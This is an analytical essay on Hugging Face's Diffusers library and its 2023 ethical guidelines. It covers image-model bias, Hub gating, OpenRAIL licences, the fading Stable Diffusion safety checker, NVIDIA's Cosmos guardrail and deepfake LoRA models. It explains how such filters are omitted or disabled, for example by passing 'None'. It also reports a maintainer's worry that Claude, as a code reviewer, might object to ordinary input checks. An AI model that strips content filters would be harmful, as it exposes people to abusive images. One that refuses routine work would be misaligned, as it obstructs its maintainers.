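Stable Diffusion 1.4's portraits came close to the workforce's gender balance in the most male and most female professions, but made balanced professions look much more male than they are. In the fifth of professions with the most Black workers, 22.1 percent of the workforce is Black. Clusters associated with "Black" contained 16.8 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's portraits for those professions and only 4.5 percent of DALL-E 2's.

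A cluster only roughly approximates how viewers would see a picture, so these percentages shouldn't be read as a head count. The team checked them by having another model write captions. Of the captions that mentioned gender, 38 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 20 percent for DALL-E 2 referred to women, compared with 47 percent in the workforce figures. The cluster shares average about 39 and 18 percent over all five groups of professions, so the two methods agree closely. The captioning and vision models also have biases, and US employment is a debatable standard for software used worldwide.

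Stable Diffusion 2 did worse than version 1.4 on women in every group, even though its makers had cleaned its training data. The cleaning may not be the cause, but Luccioni and colleagues note that DALL-E 2's creators found that filtering explicit images increased bias. A measure against one harm in the guidelines can therefore make another worse, and maintainers would not notice without tests of this kind.

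More recent models have improved unevenly. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Cascade, and found that all but the oldest were fairly balanced by sex but still lacked racial diversity. They also produced stereotyped images when a prompt called for several people together. None of the eight is newer than 2024, so these results don't cover the latest systems.

### Gates, tags and reports on the Hub

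Staged release means giving a few people access to a model before everyone else, as Stable Diffusion's creators did with researchers in August 2022. On the Hub, an owner can do this by gating a repository. The guidelines recommend restricting access "in particularly sensitive situations" but don't define them, and the owner normally decides whether to restrict access.

Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes two ways to gate a model. With automatic approval, the default once an owner turns gating on, anyone who shares their username and email address gets the files immediately. With manual approval, the owner decides on each request. Owners can also ask for a person's country, company or intended use, and require them to tick a box accepting extra terms. Automatic approval records who downloaded the model but doesn't stop anyone willing to share an email address. Manual approval can keep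 people out, but only until someone with access passes on a copy. An owner can withdraw access at any time, which stops further downloads but doesn't delete copies already downloaded.

The post's "Not For All Eyes" tag appears on the Hub as "Not For All Audiences". A repository's owner adds the tag to its description, and visitors must then click through a warning unless they have turned such warnings off. Other people can only propose the tag. Hugging Face employee giadap proposed it for one repository in *Add "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, and that repository now shows the warning. The tag protects people browsing the Hub from content they did not ask for, but it does not change what a downloaded model produces.

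The Community tab is a discussion board attached to each repository, and it also handles complaints. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who reports a repository picks a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and the report opens a public discussion on the tab. The company expects owners to make "reasonable efforts" to respond. If the community flags a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible, asking the owner to gate it or make it private, or disabling access. Disabling access is the strongest step in any of the listed measures because the company can do it without the owner's cooperation.

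In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face made consent a core value, including consent to how people's identities appear, and said it would intervene in disputes "only when necessary". Public reports work well for a biased model or a broken file because others can add evidence and see the owner's answer. They work much less well for a victim of impersonation, who would have to draw attention to the model that copies her face. The company offers an email address for concerns, but it is odd that a complaint about a whole model starts in public when complaints about individual comments go straight to its moderators.

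### OpenRAIL and its critics

The OpenRAIL licence for Stable Diffusion bans, among other things, exploiting or harming minors, harassing or defaming people, and spreading false information to hurt someone. It covers more uses than any of the technical measures, because a licence can forbid uses that no software could detect.

As with the face script, the terms also pass to derived models. Someone who publishes an adapted model may add terms but must keep the original ones and tell users about them, and anyone who adapts that model has the same duty. A person who downloads the tenth model in such a chain is still formally bound by the first model's terms.

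The list may not change behaviour. In *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor, two of the licence's drafters, concede that "the mere presence of the restrictions" might not be enough. They leave it to the licensor to decide whether and how to enforce the restrictions, and point to a clause that allows the licensor to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". The licensor could do this for a model on its own server, but not for a copy on a home computer, where it would not learn of the breach.

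The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* cites John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, who argued that use restrictions are not effective, and also raises a concern about the growing number of different licences. Supporters expect the licences to have a broader effect than lawsuits, and Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, calls them "social vehicles toward decentralized control of AI". The licence probably restrains companies with public products somewhat, because they have reputations and assets to lose and their lawyers will read the terms, but it probably does little to restrain anonymous abusers.

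Licences with behavioural-use clauses are in wide use. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues count about 40,000 repositories with such clauses by the end of 2023 in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, which argues for standard wording. In June 2025 about 77,000 models on the Hub had an OpenRAIL licence, and more than a third of them used the one written for Stable Diffusion. Many of those models' owners may have kept its terms only because they were required to, so these counts are weak evidence that developers chose the restrictions and don't show whether users obey them.

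The two sides disagree less than one might expect about whether these licences are open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition of the term, the best known, rules out limits on how people may use the software. Muñoz Ferrandis, then a lawyer at Hugging Face, told Analytics India Magazine that BigScience could not release its language model BLOOM under an open-source licence because of how people might use it, so it "felt obliged" to create a new kind of licence.

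The main disagreement is over whether the definition of open source should change. Opponents of a change want a simple rule, because if every licensor can ban uses, anyone who combines several models must check several lists, and vague bans may deter legitimate work. Supporters reply that a trained model can do harm in ways that people writing software licences never had to consider. *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, an Open Source Initiative panel proposal, asks whether the existing definition is adequate for AI. The Diffusers code itself has an ordinary open-source licence, Apache 2.0, with no use restrictions, so restrictions apply only when someone loads a model that has them.

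## What became of the commitments, 2023 to 2026

Whether the safety checker ran also depended on the model. Each model's repository contains a configuration file, written by the repository's owner, that lists the components a Diffusers pipeline should load. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, more than three months before the guidelines, and left the checker off the list, possibly because it had filtered sexual material out of the training data. Developers who switched from version 1 to version 2 therefore lost the checker even if they hadn't chosen to remove it.

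Restoring the safety checker took some care. In the forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, the user radames posted code that loads the checker by hand. Another user tried it on a model adapted with DreamBooth, and for "very NSFW images" the program returned "None" instead of a yes or no for each picture, without crashing or giving a warning. The cause was an old version of Diffusers, 0.9.0, and version 0.13.1 worked. A company with the same setup could have launched a public service believing it had a filter.

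SDXL, a larger model that Stability AI released in July 2023, was an early test of the new guidelines. This time the pipeline code didn't support the safety checker, so the maintainers had at least accepted its absence. The pipeline could add an invisible watermark, which helps people identify an image as AI-generated but doesn't stop anyone from making it. A reply in another forum thread, *SDXL Safety Checker*, offers a function that runs the old checker on SDXL's finished images. By default it returns the images unaltered and reports whether the checker flagged each one. A developer had asked for almost the same thing in the GitHub issue of 2022, but now everyone who wanted it had to paste the function into their own program. Hugging Face's pipeline for Flux, a 2024 model from Black Forest Labs, has no safety checker either.

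Safe Stable Diffusion, the only listed measure that was library code, is now deprecated. By May 2026 Hugging Face had added a notice to the pipeline's documentation page saying that it still works but that the team "won't test the pipeline anymore and won't accept any changes to it". Hugging Face advises anyone who has trouble with it to reinstall the last version of Diffusers that supported it. A developer who does so keeps the protection but can't run models that need a later version. Hugging Face probably deprecated the pipeline because of its age, since it works with the first generation of Stable Diffusion. The simplicity principle, with its promise of lean goals, even favours dropping old code. The notice doesn't mention a successor for newer models, which one might have expected under the responsibility principle.

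The original checker has lasted better. The first example in the introduction to version 0.43.0, released in November 2026, still uses Stable Diffusion 1.5. That model's configuration includes the checker, so a beginner who copies the example gets it too, but may lose it when switching to a newer model.

### The guardrail in the Cosmos pipelines

Diffusers does have much stricter filtering for one family of models, NVIDIA's Cosmos, which generates video for training robots and other machines that act in the physical world. NVIDIA's *Cosmos Guardrail* describes two stages of checks. Before generation, a keyword blocklist and a language-model filter called Aegis screen the prompt and any longer version that software has written from it. After generation, a classifier checks for unsafe frames and another filter blurs faces. The model card, NVIDIA's *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail*, gives a dog playing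 with a ball as an example of a prompt that passes and "A man wearing only socks" as one that fails.

The classifier works from image embeddings, as the 2022 checker does, but NVIDIA trained it to tell safe frames from unsafe ones, while the older checker relies on hand-set thresholds. The guardrail can also return a reason when it flags something as unsafe. The face filter pixelates every detected face larger than 20 by 20 pixels. It comes closer to dealing with deepfakes than the safety checker or SLD does. The filter suits Cosmos because a robot can usually learn a task such as folding laundry without seeing anyone's face, but it would ruin nearly every picture from a portrait generator.

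A strict filter can still be inaccurate. On the card, NVIDIA gives "Human Evaluation" as the performance metric but no scores, lists no measures against bias, and warns that the guardrail may classify indecent content as safe. Still, NVIDIA tells developers what the guardrail checks and how it can fail, whereas the original safety checker's developers left outsiders to find this out.

The guardrail is also harder to leave out. In a Stable Diffusion pipeline, a developer turns off the checker by passing "None" instead. In the pipelines described in Hugging Face's *Cosmos*, "None" is the default and makes the pipeline create the guardrail itself. An error log from one demo on the Hub shows Hugging Face's code trying to create the guardrail at startup, then stopping because part of it failed to load. For the forum user with the outdated library, the pipeline kept running and returned unchecked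 images. If a developer removes the guardrail after loading a Cosmos pipeline, the pipeline won't generate anything, and the error message cites NVIDIA's licence.

Under the January 2025 licence, a user who disables or weakens the guardrail automatically loses the right to use the model. NVIDIA relaxed this in a later version for users who substitute "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The change is sensible because a developer may have a better filter for a particular purpose. Like any OpenRAIL licensor, NVIDIA has difficulty finding out what people do on their own machines, but the guardrail in its code and the terms of its licence reinforce each other.

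| Pipeline | Content filter in Diffusers | Where the decision shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Safety checker, on by default but optional | Model's configuration and pipeline code |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | None by default, though developers can add the checker | Model's configuration |
| SDXL | None, but an optional watermark | Pipeline code |
| Flux | None | Pipeline code |
| Cosmos | Guardrail for prompts and video | Pipeline code and NVIDIA's licence |

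The maintainers accepted SDXL without a checker and Cosmos with a guardrail under the same guidelines. The main difference was that Cosmos's owner, NVIDIA, had built the guardrail, documented it as something users could not disable and made it a condition of the licence. The guidelines may have made the maintainers more willing to cooperate, but they had not led to a filter for SDXL or Flux, whose owners did not demand one. This fits the library's original aim of staying close to each model's first implementation, which was also how it got the safety checker in 2022.

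### An unchanged text in a less prominent place

In the 2023 blog post, Hugging Face called its list of safety measures "hopefully continuously expanding" and promised to adjust the guidelines as the project evolved. The guidelines page was still online in September 2025, and its six principles and five risks matched the 2023 pull request word for word. Hugging Face had added no measures to the list, although the library by then had a watermark and the Cosmos guardrail.

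Meanwhile, at least one harm had become much clearer. *Stable Diffusion*, a risk assessment by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports that people have used the model to make lifelike images of child sexual abuse and have sold them online. The guidelines mention only "sexual content generation in inappropriate contexts", a very mild description of that crime. They included a promise to adapt the principles "following emerging harms", and this was an obvious occasion to do so. A broad principle such as responsibility can cover new harms without new wording, so an unchanged text doesn't prove neglect. But the list of risks needed the most upkeep because it was the most specific part of the guidelines.

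The guidelines also became harder to find. The front page of Hugging Face's *Diffusers* documentation for version 0.31 had a sentence inviting readers to learn about the reasons for the library's design and "the ethical guidelines and safety implementations for using the library". The front page for version 0.38, issued in 2026, omits both. Hugging Face had shortened the whole page, so it had not singled out the ethics text for removal. In the introduction to version 0.43.0, the guide to the documentation covers loading models, optimisation and training, among other topics, but not ethics.

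In its December 2024 contribution guide, Hugging Face still asked contributors to become familiar with the ethical guidelines. In mid-2026, the checklist for pull requests had boxes to confirm that the contributor had read the contribution guide and the philosophy document, which sets out the library's design rules, but it had no box for the ethical guidelines.

### Rules for coding agents

In the note to a 2026 change, *update PR template and highlight AI-agent setup for contributors*, the Hugging Face team wrote that "most code contributions now involve a coding agent" (an AI program that writes and edits code). Many agents had been ignoring the project's conventions because contributors had not shown them the relevant files. The team therefore pointed contributors to a folder of agent instructions and added questions about it to the pull request checklist. Those instructions now probably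 influence more new code than the ethical guidelines do.

A May 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *integrating-models* instructions gives an agent a checklist of nine tasks for adding a model, from writing the main network to testing whether its results match the original's. The list includes adding LoRA support where applicable, but not checking whether the original has a content filter or considering how people might misuse the new pipeline. The agent should also keep the numerical logic "as close to the reference as possible". A careful agent would probably copy a filter if the original developers had included one in the code that generates images, but otherwise it could complete all nine tasks without considering whether to add one.

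Hugging Face's coding rules tell AI agents not to add "safety checks" just in case, an instruction that could be misread. It refers to defensive programming, such as code that guards against an input nobody will ever supply, not to filters that block harmful pictures. In the discussion of sayakpaul (2026), in *[ci] claude in ci*, a proposal to have Anthropic's Claude review pull requests, a maintainer found the phrase too strong. The maintainer worried that Claude might object to the ordinary checks that pipelines make on a user's input, and suggested defining the term. The phrase stayed in a later version of the rules. Nobody in that exchange mentioned content filters, but a definition would also have made clear that the instruction doesn't apply to them.

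Under the same proposal, maintainers who notice a recurring mistake can tell Claude in a comment to add a rule against it, and Claude writes the rule into the project's files for later reviews. The ethical guidelines have never had a similar mechanism. With one, a maintainer who refused a face-copying script could have recorded the reason as a precedent for the next maintainer. In mid-2026 the team reorganised the agent instructions again in Hugging Face's *[.ai] add self-review skill* and asked contributors to have their agents look for serious errors and unused code before submitting. The detailed summary of that change covers only code quality.

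### Deepfake models on public platforms

The guidelines named deepfakes and impersonation without consent as risks in 2023, and both grew quickly. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) searched the descriptions of models on the Hub and on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They identified almost 35,000 downloadable models of particular real people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96 percent of the models depicted women. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

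People often made these models with LoRA. Training one could take just 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so the hypothetical face script was close to what thousands of people were doing. The study counted models and downloads, not the images people made with them. Some downloads were surely for jokes or fan art, but many model descriptions signalled an intention to make intimate images without consent, and the hosting platforms' own terms already prohibited such models.

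Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media reported that July, in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to the Hub. As the host, Hugging Face can disable access to such models, and its 2023 policy on consent gave it grounds to act. The Diffusers maintainers could have done little, because they decide which training methods the library supports but cannot delete other people's models from the Hub. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs can choose training data and write licence terms, but they cannot recall an add-on that someone else has trained.

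The library's own contribution is hard to measure. In the introduction to version 0.43.0, Hugging Face lists kohya_ss, a popular tool for training LoRA add-ons, among the projects that use Diffusers. People can therefore use the library's code without installing it directly, but the list doesn't show how many of the 35,000 models depended on it. Other software could train them too. Removing LoRA from Diffusers would also have hurt the many people who use it to teach a model a drawing style or their own face. Moderation on the Hub was a more precise remedy, because a moderator can remove a model of one named woman without taking the training method away from everyone else.

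### The disappearance of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The most serious challenge to the reproducibility principle came in August 2024, when Runway deleted its repositories from the Hub, including the one where it had published Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model was among the most widely used for image generation, and years of research code and tutorials loaded it from Runway's address. Programs that had not already saved a copy stopped working.

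Other users soon uploaded a replacement named stable-diffusion-v1-5. On its page, they describe it as a mirror of the deleted repository and say they have no connection with Runway. Hugging Face now uses this copy in its first example for Diffusers, and lists a copy of the related inpainting model, which fills in selected parts of a picture. The copying was possible because the OpenRAIL licence allows redistribution, so the licence, which the guidelines listed as a safety measure, did at least as much for reproducibility as for safety.

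Hugging Face had promised only transparency about reproducibility, and the notice on the mirror's page more or less meets that standard. Readers of the introduction to Diffusers have to follow the link to learn that it leads to a copy. For researchers who want to repeat an old experiment, a faithful copy matters much more than that explanation. But the same licence and volunteers could also keep a model available after its owner discovered a serious danger and tried to withdraw it. Releasing a model openly means accepting that loss of control, and safeguards added after release reach only some of the copies.

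### How much to expect of a general toolbox

The project's defenders can point out that Diffusers is a toolbox. In late 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 30,000 models on the Hub that the library could load and over 14,000 other GitHub projects that used it. A small team can't examine each one. No single filter would suit them all either, because a medical researcher, a horror film-maker and a school would want an image generator to refuse different things. Anyone can also delete a filter from open code. Common Sense Media criticizes Stable Diffusion on the same grounds, arguing that open release "allows for easy removal of those protections".

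On this view, duties belong with the companies that train models and those that run public services. Some services do accept them. Replicate, which runs AI models for customers on its own servers, says in *Safety checking* that it turns on a safety checker for images made through its website with SDXL, Flux and all their adapted versions. It admits that the checker is sometimes "too restrictive". Replicate controls the computer that makes the image, so users cannot get round the filter by deleting a line of code, as they can with Hugging Face's downloaded library.

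This defence is convincing for deepfakes, because a host can judge models one at a time and a library can't. It is a weaker defence of the checker's disappearance. The Cosmos pipelines show that the maintainers could build a filter into a general toolbox when a model's owner wanted one. Even a default that users can remove has some value, because many never change it. One of the face-swapping developers had conceded this about restrictions in their own software.

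Leaving safety checks to public services also means that each service has to add its own. On Hugging Face's site, radames proposed adding a checker to one SDXL demo, which took a new 137-line file and 34 more lines in the demo itself. In the Stable Diffusion 2 thread, someone from a start-up that generated large numbers of images asked how much time the checker would add, because the company could not afford to find out by experiment. The maintainers could have answered that for everyone by releasing a tested optional filter and publishing figures for its speed and errors. A shortage of engineers had held up such work in 2022.
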